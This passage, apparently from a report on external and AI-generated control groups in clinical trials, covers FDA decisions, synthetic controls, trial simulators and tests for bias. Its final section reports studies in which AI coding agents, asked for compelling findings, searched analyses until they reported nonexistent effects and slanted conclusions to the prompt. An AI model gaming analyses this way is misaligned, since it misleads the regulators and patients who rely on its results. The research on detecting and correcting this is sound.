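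On 20 November 2026 Capricor disclosed a second refusal from the FDA. In an unusual public statement, the agency accused the company of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of blinding and after-the-fact changes to the analysis plan (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). Capricor stands by its data, and by early December it was disputing the agency's account and promising to pursue every available path (Corbit, 2026, *A Letter That Never Arrived*).

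The external control misled no regulator here, because the FDA never relied on it, but no randomised trial has confirmed its result either. HOPE-3 shows that random assignment protects a comparison only while the analysis plan stays fixed. It does not prove that deramiocel is useless, since a real difference can fall short of statistical significance in a trial of about 100 patients.

### Two more refusals

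Biohaven used an external control after it already had better evidence from a randomised trial, which is an unusual order. Its drug troriluzole is for spinocerebellar ataxia, a group of inherited diseases that gradually destroy coordination. The trial found no significant benefit after 48 weeks. The company then compared patients who had taken the drug for three years with untreated patients from two registries, and reported that the drug slowed decline by 50% to 70%. The FDA refused to approve the drug in November 2025, citing bias and unmeasured confounding. A sponsor that turns to an external control after its randomised trial has failed knows which result it needs before it makes the comparison. Still, the two results do not strictly conflict, because a benefit might take three years to appear in a slow disease.

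In February 2026 the agency also declined to approve Regenxbio's gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare childhood disease in which sugars that the body cannot break down damage the brain and other organs. It questioned whether the untreated children in the external control were comparable to the treated children, and whether the surrogate endpoint, a substance in the spinal fluid, predicted any benefit. Both refusals show that the FDA was willing to reject an external control, but they do not establish that one misled anyone.

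### What separates the good cases from the bad

| Case | Course without the treatment | What the comparison measured | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dose chemotherapy | Varies widely with hidden spread | Relapse or death | Contradicted it; the comparison misled practice |
| Eteplirsen | Certain decline, at very different speeds | Distance walked | None yet |
| Elevidys | Young boys may still be improving | Rated movements | Contradicted the size of the effect; approval rested on a surrogate |
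| AMT-130 | Certain decline, at varying speeds | Rated movement, thinking and function | Due around 2030 |
| Zolgensma, type 1 | Almost uniform | Sitting, survival | Supports it |
| Deramiocel | Slow and variable | Heart scans, arm function | No significant benefit in the FDA's analysis |

An objective outcome is not enough to make an external control reliable. Relapse and death are much harder to influence than the result of a walking test, yet the most harmful comparison used them. Objective outcomes remove the errors that come from hope and encouragement, but not those that come from who gets into the trial.

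A large effect is reassuring only if it is large compared with the errors that such comparisons produce. Comparisons with historical controls suggested that high-dose chemotherapy had a benefit of at least 20 percentage points, where randomised trials found almost none. For Elevidys, the estimate from the external comparison was nearly two points higher on the movement scale than the randomised estimate. In the AMT-130 data, switching from one version of a registry to another changed the four-year estimate by a third of a point, almost half of the benefit measured with the updated control.

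Predictability probably matters most, because it limits how much the selection of patients can distort the results. If no untreated baby ever sits, a sponsor cannot assemble a group of untreated babies in which half sit, however carefully it picks the healthiest. When outcomes vary among untreated patients, some will do as well as the treated group, and a trial's entry criteria may favour those patients.

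A regulator can quantify this by estimating what share of untreated patients do at least as well as the average treated patient. When the outcome is whether children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy can sit, the share is close to zero. For AMT-130, the updated three-year results imply that individual patients' changes have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If those changes follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of untreated patients would lose no more than 0.28 points, the average loss among treated patients. It would not be hard to find twelve or fifteen such people among patients fit enough for a day of brain surgery.

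## Comparison groups predicted or generated by AI

In a clinical trial, a digital twin is meant to predict how a participant would have done without the treatment. This would help when untreated patients fare very differently from one another, as in Huntington's disease. Engineers use the term for a computer model of one particular machine, such as a jet engine, that is kept up to date with live data. Medical researchers use it more loosely. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) sorts the medical uses into five levels, from one predicted number per patient to trials in which a model generates every patient and every outcome.

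The most important question for a regulator is whether the trial still has a randomised control group. If it does, the predictions only make the comparison between two groups of real patients more precise, but if they replace the control group, the result depends on the model being right. The same software can do both, so a regulator can learn very little about how far to trust the result from the name "digital twin" in a submission.

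### Predictions that adjust a randomised trial

The best-established method is PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), who worked at the company Unlearn.AI, set it out in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*. It works like this:

1. Before the trial, the sponsor trains a model on past patients who had a placebo or standard care. The model predicts a patient's outcome from characteristics recorded at the start. Any kind of model will do.
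2. The sponsor fixes the model and checks on separate data how closely its predictions track real outcomes. It uses that figure to decide how many people to enrol.
3. The trial randomises participants as usual. The model gives everyone in both groups a predicted outcome without the drug, using only information from before treatment.
4. A regression estimates the difference between the two groups' real outcomes, with the prediction as one of the characteristics it adjusts for.

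Much of the noise in a trial comes from differences in how patients would have done regardless of treatment, and adjusting for their predicted outcomes removes some of it. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, an adjusted trial of 300 people is about as precise as an unadjusted trial of 400.

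A bad model loses this gain but does no other harm. Suppose a drug is useless and patients lose five points on a memory test during the trial. The model, trained on sicker people, predicts a loss of seven. Because the trial assigned the drug at random, the average prediction is about seven in both groups and the average loss is about five in both. The analysis compares the groups with each other, not with their predictions, so the two-point error cancels out. If the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, their weight in the regression is close to zero. Schuler and colleagues simulated trials whose patients differed from those in the training data. Most of the extra precision vanished, but the estimates were no worse than with ordinary adjustment.

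The gains are modest. For Alzheimer's disease, Schuler and colleagues trained a model on 6,919 patients and got a correlation of 0.44, enough to cut the size of a trial by about 19%. But one part of the memory test that patients took at the start had a correlation of 0.39 alone, enough for a cut of about 15%, so machine learning added only about four percentage points. Yang and colleagues report that a later reanalysis of AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial with 453 participants, implied a reduction of 9% to 15% with digital twins.

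The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepts the method for the main analysis of mid- and late-stage randomised trials with continuous outcomes, such as test scores, rather than yes-or-no outcomes or survival times. The sponsor must fix the prediction model in advance and build it from data independent of the trial. The agency agreed that the false-positive rate does not depend on how good the model is, so it could qualify the method without qualifying any particular way of building the model.

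The EMA's reservations were mostly about trial size. A model usually predicts less well in a new trial than in the data used to develop it, so the company suggested multiplying the correlation by a safety factor, close to 1 after thorough outside validation and perhaps 0.5 without it. In the Alzheimer's example, a factor of 0.5 would cut the reduction in trial size from 19% to 5%. The EMA also wants sponsors to show that PROCOVA performs better than ordinary adjustment, and to keep trials large enough to detect side effects.

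Sponsors have an unusually strong incentive here not to exaggerate their model's accuracy, because a sponsor that does so will enrol too few patients and may miss a real benefit. This incentive protects against exaggeration only if the sponsor prespecifies the model.

### Predictions that replace the control group

Without a control group, the analyst subtracts each treated patient's predicted outcome from the real one and averages the differences. In the memory example, patients on the useless drug lose five points and the model predicts a loss of seven, so the drug appears to save two. The model's average error among the trial's patients biases the estimated effect by the same amount. The sponsor therefore benefits if the model predicts worse outcomes than patients would have had without treatment.

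The exchangeability problem also arises when a model uses data from past patients to predict outcomes for new ones. Yang, a statistician at the drug company AbbVie, points out that a model that predicts well for past patients can still make large errors in the current trial, because the patients, their care or the way staff measure outcomes may have changed.

Replacing a control group also requires predictions that are right on average. PROCOVA can benefit from a model that ranks patients correctly by how well they will do, even if every prediction is two points too low. But good ranking does not ensure a correct average, as the German banks' risk models showed.

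*Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review, suggests that generative models "may account for hidden confounding variables" because they can map complicated causal relationships. This is plausible only if the records contain indirect signs of the missing variable. For example, a model might infer disease severity from a pattern of blood tests and prescriptions, but a conventional adjustment could use the same signs. If the records contain no trace of severity, neither a generative model nor reweighting can recover it.

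Unlearn.AI's post *Synthetic Control Groups Don't Work* argues that ruling out other explanations for a difference between the groups requires special knowledge that nobody can verify or falsify. The company has an interest in this conclusion because its own PROCOVA is the alternative, but the argument holds up even if readers don't trust the company.

### Why more synthetic patients add no information

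Suppose 20 of 50 real untreated patients respond, a rate of 40%. The standard error, which measures how far such a rate typically falls from the true one, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A generator trained on those 50 patients produces 5,000 synthetic ones, of whom about 40% respond. Putting 5,000 into the same formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points.

The generated patients add no evidence about untreated patients beyond what the 50 real records contain, because the generator calculates them from those records and some random numbers. If the true rate is 47% and these 50 patients happened to do badly, the generator will reproduce their 40% rate however many patients it makes. The real standard error is still about 7 points.

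Treating synthetic controls as real patients produces false positives even when the generator is perfect and the 50 patients it learned from are a fair sample. If a sponsor tests a useless drug in another 50 patients and counts 5,000 synthetic controls as real, the result will be statistically significant about 16% of the time instead of 5%. With 200 treated patients, the figure rises to about 37%, because the larger trial shrinks the calculated margin of error but not the uncertainty about the controls.

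*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that when researchers use maximum likelihood, a standard way of estimating quantities from data, they cannot add information to their own data by generating more from it. Someone else's synthetic data can add information because it is based on other patients, but an analyst who doesn't know how much information went into the generator is liable to report too small a standard error. A regulator should therefore ask how many real patients a synthetic group is based on, and treat that number as the upper limit on the group's size.

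Widening the margin of error helps only sometimes. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (2023) found in experiments that a corrected standard error brought false positives back to about 5% for generators based on conventional statistical models, but not for deep-learning generators, which added uncertainty that the correction did not capture.

Synthetic patients can make even a randomised trial unreliable. Some researchers have proposed making artificial copies of the recruited patients and analysing them alongside the real ones. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) warns that the usual tests and confidence intervals then lose their guarantees, and that the estimate may be better or worse than the one from the real patients alone. The method in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) is safer because it lets the analyst cap the extra false positives in advance. A regulator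 willing to accept one additional percentage point would face a false positive rate of at most 6% instead of 5%. In simulations where the synthetic data falsely indicated an effect, false positives rose but stayed under the cap. The method still needs real data to test the synthetic data against, and a single-arm trial has no real controls.

### The leukaemia trial with its placebo group removed

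The most striking result in favour of generated controls comes from SORAML, a trial of the drug sorafenib in acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. All patients received chemotherapy and were randomly assigned to take either sorafenib or a placebo with it. *Molecularly Targeted Therapy in Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, a review, reports that after three years, 40% of the sorafenib group were alive without relapse or treatment failure, compared with 22% of the placebo group.

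In a 2026 preprint that Yang and colleagues discuss, Kakularam and colleagues removed a trial's placebo group and tried to recreate it with synthetic patients. They trained a generative model on 1,377 patients from earlier trials and a registry, then matched synthetic patients to the 134 people who had taken sorafenib. The hazard ratio was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.90) with the synthetic controls and 0.64 (0.47 to 0.87) with the real placebo group.

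This shows that the approach can work where there are plenty of records from patients on a standard treatment. It also rules out large errors, such as synthetic patients dying at twice the correct rate. But the placebo group was small, so its result was uncertain. A rough calculation from the confidence interval suggests that the synthetic patients' event rate could have been about 20% too high or too low without the comparison revealing it. If the rate were 20% too high, a useless drug could appear to cut the rate of relapse and death by a sixth.

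The researchers also knew the answer, which had been public since 2015. One success is weak evidence of how often the method fails, particularly if failures are less likely to be published. A real single-arm trial would have no placebo group, so nobody could check whether the method had succeeded. Yang and colleagues add that the interval of 0.48 to 0.90 leaves out the generative model's uncertainty, and they class the result as exploratory.

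Three members of the SORAML team, Eckardt, Bornhäuser and Middeke, warn in *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that a sponsor could generate a large number of synthetic patients and keep the ones that suit it. A sponsor could also choose among whole control groups. Suppose a validated model with a true response rate of 40% generates 100 control groups of 134 patients each. By chance alone, the group with the lowest response rate would have a rate of about 29%. Compared with that group, a useless drug would appear to raise the response rate by about 11 percentage points, even though every synthetic patient was a legitimate product of the model.

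Making each group larger reduces this kind of luck but brings back the false precision. Eckardt and colleagues would instead have an independent party generate the controls and withhold them until the sponsor has finished collecting data on the treated patients. That would stop the sponsor from choosing a favorable control group, but the controls would still reproduce any bias in the training data.

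### Do a simulator's predictions depend on the treatment?

Some developers go further and simulate whole trials, including the drug's effect. They usually support such a simulator by citing its held-out accuracy, which is how well it predicts results it did not see in training. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested how much of that accuracy depends on the drug.

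Koyun began with 30,119 completed mid- and late-stage trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, and could extract 9,996 contrasts from 7,207 of them. A contrast is the result in a treated group minus the result in its comparison group. Models could learn from results posted before 2023. The main test used 878 later contrasts with yes-or-no outcomes, from 655 trials.

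Each model had a blind copy. The copy received the same description of the disease, the outcome, the entry criteria, the trial's design and the type of comparison group, but nothing that named or described the treatment. Koyun defines interventional skill as

1 − (squared error of the full model ÷ squared error of the blind copy).

The skill is 0.20 if knowing the treatment removes a fifth of the blind copy's error, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the predictions worse. The table also gives each model's ordinary accuracy, which is the share of error it removes compared with predicting the average effect every time.

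| Model | Error removed, treatment shown | Error removed, treatment hidden | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator trained on the registry | 21% | 30% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 46% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 29% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 36% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

The simulator trained on the registry appears to do reasonably well in the first column, but it did better without information about what the drug was. Koyun attributes most of the negative score to how the software mixed the drug's description with other text. Alternative versions scored between −0.05 and −0.01, which suggests that the simulator had no detectable skill. Previous trials of the same drug did not help either.

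Claude Sonnet 5, a frontier language model given only the registered protocol, showed some skill but scored below 0.82, the highest score that random noise in the trials would have allowed. Swapping the two groups should reverse the sign of the predicted effect. When Koyun swapped them in a version of the prompt, Claude's prediction changed sign 86% of the time, compared with 7% for the registry simulator's. Replacing the drug with an irrelevant one, such as the allergy medicine loratadine, made Claude's predictions worse than naming no drug, but Claude kept about four-fifths of its ordinary accuracy when the treatment was hidden. It was also overconfident, as its 90% intervals contained the real result only 70% of the time.

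Haiku could still guess the type of drug from the text left in the blind copies 45% of the time, against 2% by chance, because a trial's entry criteria often reveal the treatment. The scores measure only what the specific drug adds to what the rest of the protocol implies, so they understate how much the models' predictions depend on the treatment in total.

The language models' training data may have included the results of these trials. Koyun could not check this for the two Claude models, because almost none of the test trials came after their training data ended. Koyun used Llama instead, whose training data ends in December 2023, and found 217 contrasts from trials that finished and reported after that date. Llama's interventional skill was 0.01 on those contrasts and 0.10 on the rest.

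The scores are too uncertain to confirm memorisation, although the pattern looks like it. The interval around 0.01 runs from −0.10 to 0.12, and the difference between the two scores could be anywhere from a drop of 0.24 to a rise of 0.06. The data are consistent with both full memorisation and none. A second version of the prompt gave 0.09 on both sets, but it included group descriptions that sponsors had posted with the results, which can contain clues to the outcome. These tests therefore don't establish where Claude Sonnet 5's 0.20 came from.

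A simulator's accuracy on held-out trials is weak evidence because trials resemble one another. Suppose drugs for a certain bowel disease usually beat placebo by about 15 percentage points. A simulator that predicts 15 points for every new drug will be right most of the time, but it will also predict 15 points for a useless one. A regulator needs to know whether a particular drug is an exception, and it can't learn that from a good average score on other drugs. Comparing the simulator with a blind copy, which has no information about the drug, takes only one extra training run or prompt, so a regulator could reasonably ask every sponsor for this comparison.

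A model that only generates untreated patients does not have to predict what the new drug does, so a low interventional skill would not disqualify it. But its held-out accuracy misleads if the developer tests it on a random tenth of the old patients. Those patients come from the same hospitals and years as the rest, so they cannot show how the model will do in a new trial. Leaving out whole trials, or the most recent years, is a harder and fairer test. When Koyun used the registry simulator to predict each group's event rate separately in later trials, the simulator removed less than a quarter of the error.

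### Very rare diseases

The case for AI-generated controls is strongest for diseases so rare that a randomised trial might never finish. *Strategic roadmap for delivery of clinical trials*, a consensus paper on rare childhood brain tumours, describes a possible role for external or synthetic controls in such diseases. Eckardt and colleagues add that trials often compete for the same few patients, so a patient who joins one trial's control group is unavailable to the others. Privacy rules can also keep hospitals in different countries from pooling their records, though a hospital might be allowed to share synthetic patient records when it could not share real ones.

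The data-sharing argument is the strongest of these, and it doesn't require synthetic patients to add information. They would stand in for real records that the analyst isn't allowed to see, with a margin of error based on the number of real patients. But privacy is hardest to protect in these diseases. Generative models can memorise records, and Yang and colleagues note that patients in rare subgroups are especially easy to re-identify. Altering the data more would protect patients better but make the data less useful.

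The other arguments support external controls in general, not specifically those generated by AI. The consensus paper's example is a trial of selumetinib, a drug for inoperable nerve tumours, which compared 50 treated children with 92 real patients from another study. Eckardt and colleagues accept that a generator cannot create patients "from thin air" and works best for standard treatments with plenty of records. Acute myeloid leukaemia meets those conditions, but researchers also managed to run a randomised trial in that disease. Rarer diseases provide less data for training. A model could use patterns from related diseases, but then somebody has to show that the diseases progress alike, which requires data on the rare one.

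When a small external control is already convincing, generating more patients from it adds only false confidence. None of the 23 untreated babies in the Zolgensma comparison learned to sit unaided. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, which is far too low to explain why 13 of the 22 treated babies sat. A generator trained on the 23 could produce 10,000 simulated babies who never sit, which would appear to lower the limit to 0.03%. This would not strengthen the case for the therapy, and in a disease where some untreated children do improve, a limit that is too low by a factor of 400 could lead a regulator to approve a useless drug.

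## Testing a submission for bias

Nobody can confirm exchangeability from the data in a single-arm trial, but when exchangeability fails, there are often signs of it elsewhere. An overseer can look for these signs or require the sponsor to do so. Because the sponsor benefits if the submission passes, the overseer also has to know how a biased submission could pass.

### Outcomes the drug cannot affect

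A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected bias would. If the treated group and the comparison group differ on this outcome by more than chance can explain, then the groups differ in something other than the treatment.

Flu vaccines provide the best-known example. Vaccinated older people die less often in winter than unvaccinated ones. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues compared the two groups before the flu season began, when there was almost no flu for the vaccine to prevent. Even then, the vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die, a larger difference than the 44% found during the season. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from who got vaccinated, probably because people who were already very ill tended not to get vaccinated.

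*Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (2026) applies the idea to HIV prevention. A participant's risk depends on how common HIV is among the people around them, which the study's data do not record. Other sexually transmitted infections partly reflect the same risk, and an HIV drug cannot affect infections people had before they joined the trial. If the trial's participants had fewer of these infections at the start than the external controls did, they were probably at lower risk of HIV.

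The study also tries to remove the bias. The correction requires a second variable that tracks local HIV risk but does not itself affect either kind of infection. It also requires that the earlier infections did not influence who joined the trial. No data can fully confirm these conditions, so the correction replaces one unverifiable assumption with others.

A negative control can reveal only the biases that affect it. In the example of the useless drug tested on mostly mild cases, comparing rates of broken bones would reveal the bias only if severity also affected the risk of breaking a bone. The comparison also would not reveal that trial staff scanned tumours more often than hospitals did. A sponsor could therefore pass by choosing an outcome with little connection to the disease, or one too rare to show a difference. With 100 patients in each group and an outcome that affects 5% of them,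 the 95% interval for the difference extends about six percentage points either way. The overseer should choose the negative controls. It should also ask for the intervals, because "no significant difference" may mean only that the groups were small.

### Recovering a known answer

A regulator can also require the sponsor to show that its data and method give the right answer in a case where the answer is already known. The sponsor takes a finished randomised trial in the same disease, replaces its control group with external controls built in the same way as those in the submission, and compares the result with the trial's original one. This calibration checks for many sources of error at once, including unrecorded confounders, differences in measurement and mistakes in the code.

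Reproducing the result of a single reference trial proves little. About two-thirds of RCT-DUPLICATE's estimates fell within the original trial's confidence interval. At that rate, a sponsor that tried three reference trials would have about a 96% chance of at least one success to report. The sponsor could also pick a small trial with a confidence interval wide enough to contain almost any estimate, or adjust its method until the method reproduced the published result.

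A set of past comparisons is more informative. Incerti, Bretscher and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analytic framework to adjust for bias in external control studies*, used 14 comparisons from trials in advanced lung cancer by the drug company Roche. For each, they built an external control from American medical records, applying the trial's entry criteria and weighting patients on age, sex, race, smoking, type and stage of cancer, and time since diagnosis. They compared the trial's control group with the external one. Neither group had received the experimental drug, so a perfect external control would have given a hazard ratio of 1.

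The average hazard ratio was 0.907, meaning that patients in the trials' control groups died at a rate about 9% lower than that of the external controls. A comparison with those external controls would therefore have favored any new drug. The individual hazard ratios ranged from 0.54 to 1.59, partly because some of the trials were small.

To correct a new single-arm trial, the analyst divides its hazard ratio by the average bias. In the researchers' example, a hazard ratio of 0.70 becomes 0.70 / 0.907, or 0.77. The analyst also widens the confidence interval, because the bias varied between studies and its size in the new trial is unknown. After the correction, the example's result was no longer statistically significant. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that even with unlimited patients, the uncorrected hazard ratio would have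 to be below about 0.71 for the corrected one to be significant.

The researchers worked for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate this bias. But the correction depends on the new trial resembling the reference studies, and a sponsor would prefer reference studies in which the external controls did well. Dropping one outlying study, which had only 54 patients in its control group, raised the average bias from 9% to 12%. The overseer should therefore choose the reference studies or require the sponsor to use every eligible one. If an AI model extracted or generated the controls, the calibration should use the same version of that model.

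In simulations, Incerti and colleagues got unbiased corrections with as few as four reference studies, but with so few they were less likely to detect a drug that worked. Many rare diseases may have fewer than four such studies.

### How large an error would change the answer

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst works out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. This threshold is called the tipping point.

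Suppose a sponsor treats 100 patients and loses track of ten. Of the other 90, 54 respond, compared with 42 of 100 external controls. If none of the missing patients responded, the response rates are 54% and 42%, and the difference is no longer significant. It is significant only if at least two of the ten responded (56% against 42%, p = 0.048). That is plausible if the ten moved house, but much less so if they left because the drug was not working. A sponsor could make this test too easy to pass by varying only the outcomes of its own missing patients and ignoring gaps in the controls' records, which are often larger.

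Zhu and colleagues describe a similar test for any bias that remains after adjustment. The analyst subtracts an assumed bias from the estimate and increases it until the confidence interval reaches zero, which is the tipping point. For the useless drug with 48 responders against 32, the interval runs from about 3 to 29 points, so the tipping point is about 3 points. With 1,000 patients in each group, it would rise to about 12 points, still below the actual bias of 16. To interpret a tipping point, a regulator therefore needs an estimate of the likely bias, which calibration can supply.

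*A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (Gordon and Schuler, 2025) gives a way to calculate the largest bias that unrecorded patient characteristics could cause in hybrid trials, which add outside patients to the control group. The analyst has to state how much those characteristics could improve predictions of the outcome and of whether a patient came from the trial or from outside. In the paper's simulations, the true bias reliably fell within the calculated limit, and using the limit brought false positives back under control. A sponsor could still pass by assuming that the unrecorded characteristics matter little, so the regulator could require it to assume that they matter at least as much as the strongest recorded one.

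#### The confounding E-value

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simpler measure in 2017, the confounding E-value (unrelated to the e-values that work like bets). It measures how strong an unrecorded cause would need to be to explain away a result completely. It is calculated from the risk ratio, RR, the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in the other.

Suppose the cause is a times as common among treated patients as among controls, and makes recovery b times as likely. It can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

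ab / (a + b − 1).

Setting a and b both equal to E, and the whole expression equal to RR, gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio (RR) of 2, E is 2 + √2, or 3.41. To explain the whole association, an unrecorded cause would have to be 3.41 times as common among the treated patients and also make recovery 3.41 times as likely. Either figure can be lower if the other is higher. For example, a cause that made recovery ten times as likely would need to be only 2.25 times as common among the treated patients. If RR is below 1, the analyst uses 1/RR to calculate E.

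For the useless drug, RR is 48/32, or 1.5, and E is 2.37. Mild disease was 2.33 times as common in the treated group and made recovery three times as likely, so it could inflate RR by a factor of up to 1.6. This ordinary difference in severity is more than enough to explain the result, though a regulator might have found an E of 2.37 reassuring. A stricter test uses the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. Here it is about 1.3, so a much weaker cause could have made the result non-significant.

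The confounding E-value depends only on the reported effect, so other errors that inflate the effect also improve the score. In the earlier example of immortal time bias, where a useless drug appeared to halve mortality, the confounding E-value is 3.41, although there was no confounding.

A sponsor can also raise the E-value by putting an odds ratio into the formula when the outcome is common. The odds ratio for 48 responders against 32 is 1.96, which would give an E-value of 3.3 instead of 2.4.

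### Choosing the controls after seeing how they fared

Most of these tests cannot detect outcome-dependent selection, because the sponsor can choose genuine patients, measured correctly, who happened to do badly. In an example from *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2025), three historical trials of equal size had control response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, an average of 20%. Dropping the trial with the 25% rate lowers the average to 17.5%. The sponsor can usually find a respectable reason for dropping it, such as the trial's age or a different definition of response.

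In a single-arm trial, this 2.5-point shift changes the estimated benefit by the same amount. If a sponsor gave a useless drug to 200 patients with a true response rate of 20% and tested the result against a fixed benchmark of 17.5%, the drug would pass about 13% of the time instead of at most 2.5%.

Dynamic borrowing gives hybrid trials some protection by giving external controls less weight the more they conflict with the randomised ones. Chiam and colleagues simulated how much it helps. In their main example, a new trial randomised 60 patients and could add controls from eight historical trials with 30 control patients each. Response rates varied moderately between trials around an average of 20%. The researchers ran each scenario 10,000 times with different rules for choosing the historical trials, then repeated this with response rates that had risen over time. The analysis should have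 given a useless drug a 2.5% chance of success.

| Historical trials used | False positives | False positives if response rates had risen over time | Chance of detecting a real 20-point benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.2% | 39% |
| All eight | 2.6% | 4.0% | 53% |
| All but one, dropped at random | 2.6% | 4.0% | 52% |
| All but the one with the highest response rate | 3.5% | 5.3% | 57% |
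| Only those with response rates of 20% or less | 5.3% | 6.5% | 61% |
| The set most likely to make the new trial succeed | 6.2% | 7.3% | 60% |

(The last column assumes no change over time.)

Dynamic borrowing gave only partial protection. With 30 randomised controls, a response rate of 20% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the method can't distinguish 17.5% from 20%. Dropping an unusual trial also makes the remaining trials' results more similar, which can increase the weight the method gives them. Chiam and colleagues found the same problem with a simpler method that pools the controls unless a test finds a significant difference. Enlarging the new trial to 500 patients lowered the worst false-positive rate only to 4.4%.

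The researchers' real example is a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Fourteen of 24 treated patients responded, compared with one of six on placebo, but the trial had too few patients to meet their criterion for success. The drug met it when they added the placebo groups from all eight earlier trials, with an estimated benefit of 34 percentage points. It also met it when they used only the earlier trial that maximised the chance of success, but this choice of controls raised the estimated benefit by ten points, to 44.

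An overseer should ask the sponsor which sources it considered, when it learned the outcomes in each, and why it rejected the ones it did not use. The overseer should then rerun the analysis with the rejected sources included. A sponsor could still pass this test by leaving a source off the list or by writing entry criteria that exclude it. To address this, Chiam and colleagues suggest a tipping-point analysis, in which the analyst adds an imaginary historical trial and finds what response rate in that trial would overturn the result. If an ordinary rate would overturn it, the overseer should search for missing trials itself. Even a single registry can supply more than one control group, as the two versions of the AMT-130 comparison showed.

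### Searching across analyses

A sponsor can also keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. If it runs 20 independent analyses of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. (The earlier figure of 40% counted only results that favour the drug.)

The 64% falls if the analyses are correlated, as analyses of the same patients are. If every pair of the 20 results has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive is about 42%. At 0.9 it is about 15%, and if the analyses are all identical it is 5%. But correlation protects less when analyses are easy to run in large numbers. With a thousand analyses correlated at 0.9, the chance rises to about one in three.

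*The Certainty Bound* (2026) works out the extreme case, in which a researcher can keep searching until something is significant. A significant result is then certain whether or not the drug works, so finding one does not change the probability that it does.

A sponsor that uses a language model to extract data from medical notes can introduce bias before the statistical analysis begins, by trying different prompts until the data give the answer it wants. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes that researchers commit to an analysis before the release of the model that will carry it out. This prevents trial runs on that model, although a sponsor could still test prompts on its predecessor if the two models extract similar data.

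### Do AI analysts search for favourable results?

AI agents often report effects that don't exist when someone asks for an interesting result, according to Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked AI agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the regression. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 usable datasets. In the same kind of test, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time.

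The agents often tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not work, because the data had also influenced which tests they counted. The researchers' solution relies on an AI agent's ability to start again with no memory of its first attempt, which a person cannot do. They drew hundreds of small random samples from the dataset, ran the agent afresh on each, and recorded how often it chose the same analysis as before. They compared samples in which that analysis looked at least as good as in the original data with those in which it looked worse.

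GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis in 10.1% of the favourable samples and 0.3% of the others. The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when it looks that good) ÷ (overall chance of choosing it).

The median λ was 19, so a reported p-value of 0.002 would become about 0.04 after correction. An agent that ignores the results has a λ of 1, so its p-values need no correction.

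| GPT-6-Luna's datasets | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated programme with no effect | 98% | 5.1% |
| Data from three real studies, with treatments that had no effect | 97% | 5.9% |
| Simulated programme that raises employment by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated programme that raises employment by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction reduces power somewhat. A test fixed in advance would have detected the 6.2-point effect 79% of the time. A regulator could demand this test from a sponsor that used an agent, but the method assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and that nobody rewrote the prompt after seeing results. A sponsor could try different analyses for a month, write the most favorable one into a fresh prompt and submit that session. The agent would then choose the same analysis every time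 and pass with a λ of 1.

The prompt can strongly affect whether an AI analyst endorses a hypothesis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* covered 4,946 runs with four models, three datasets and five styles of prompt. Agents endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often when the prompt encouraged them to hunt for support than when it described the hypothesis as implausible. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible made little difference. An AI auditor read every session and rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive prompt and 23% of those with the neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in endorsement rates but did not close it.

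*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It covers 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex on a question about immigration and support for social policy that many human teams had already analysed. Telling the agents that they opposed immigration changed their methods but not their average estimates or conclusions. But Gunsilius and colleagues describe another experiment on the same question in which agents with opposing views of immigration reported widely varying estimates. An overseer therefore cannot assume that an agent is neutral or biased without testing the agent and prompt the sponsor used.

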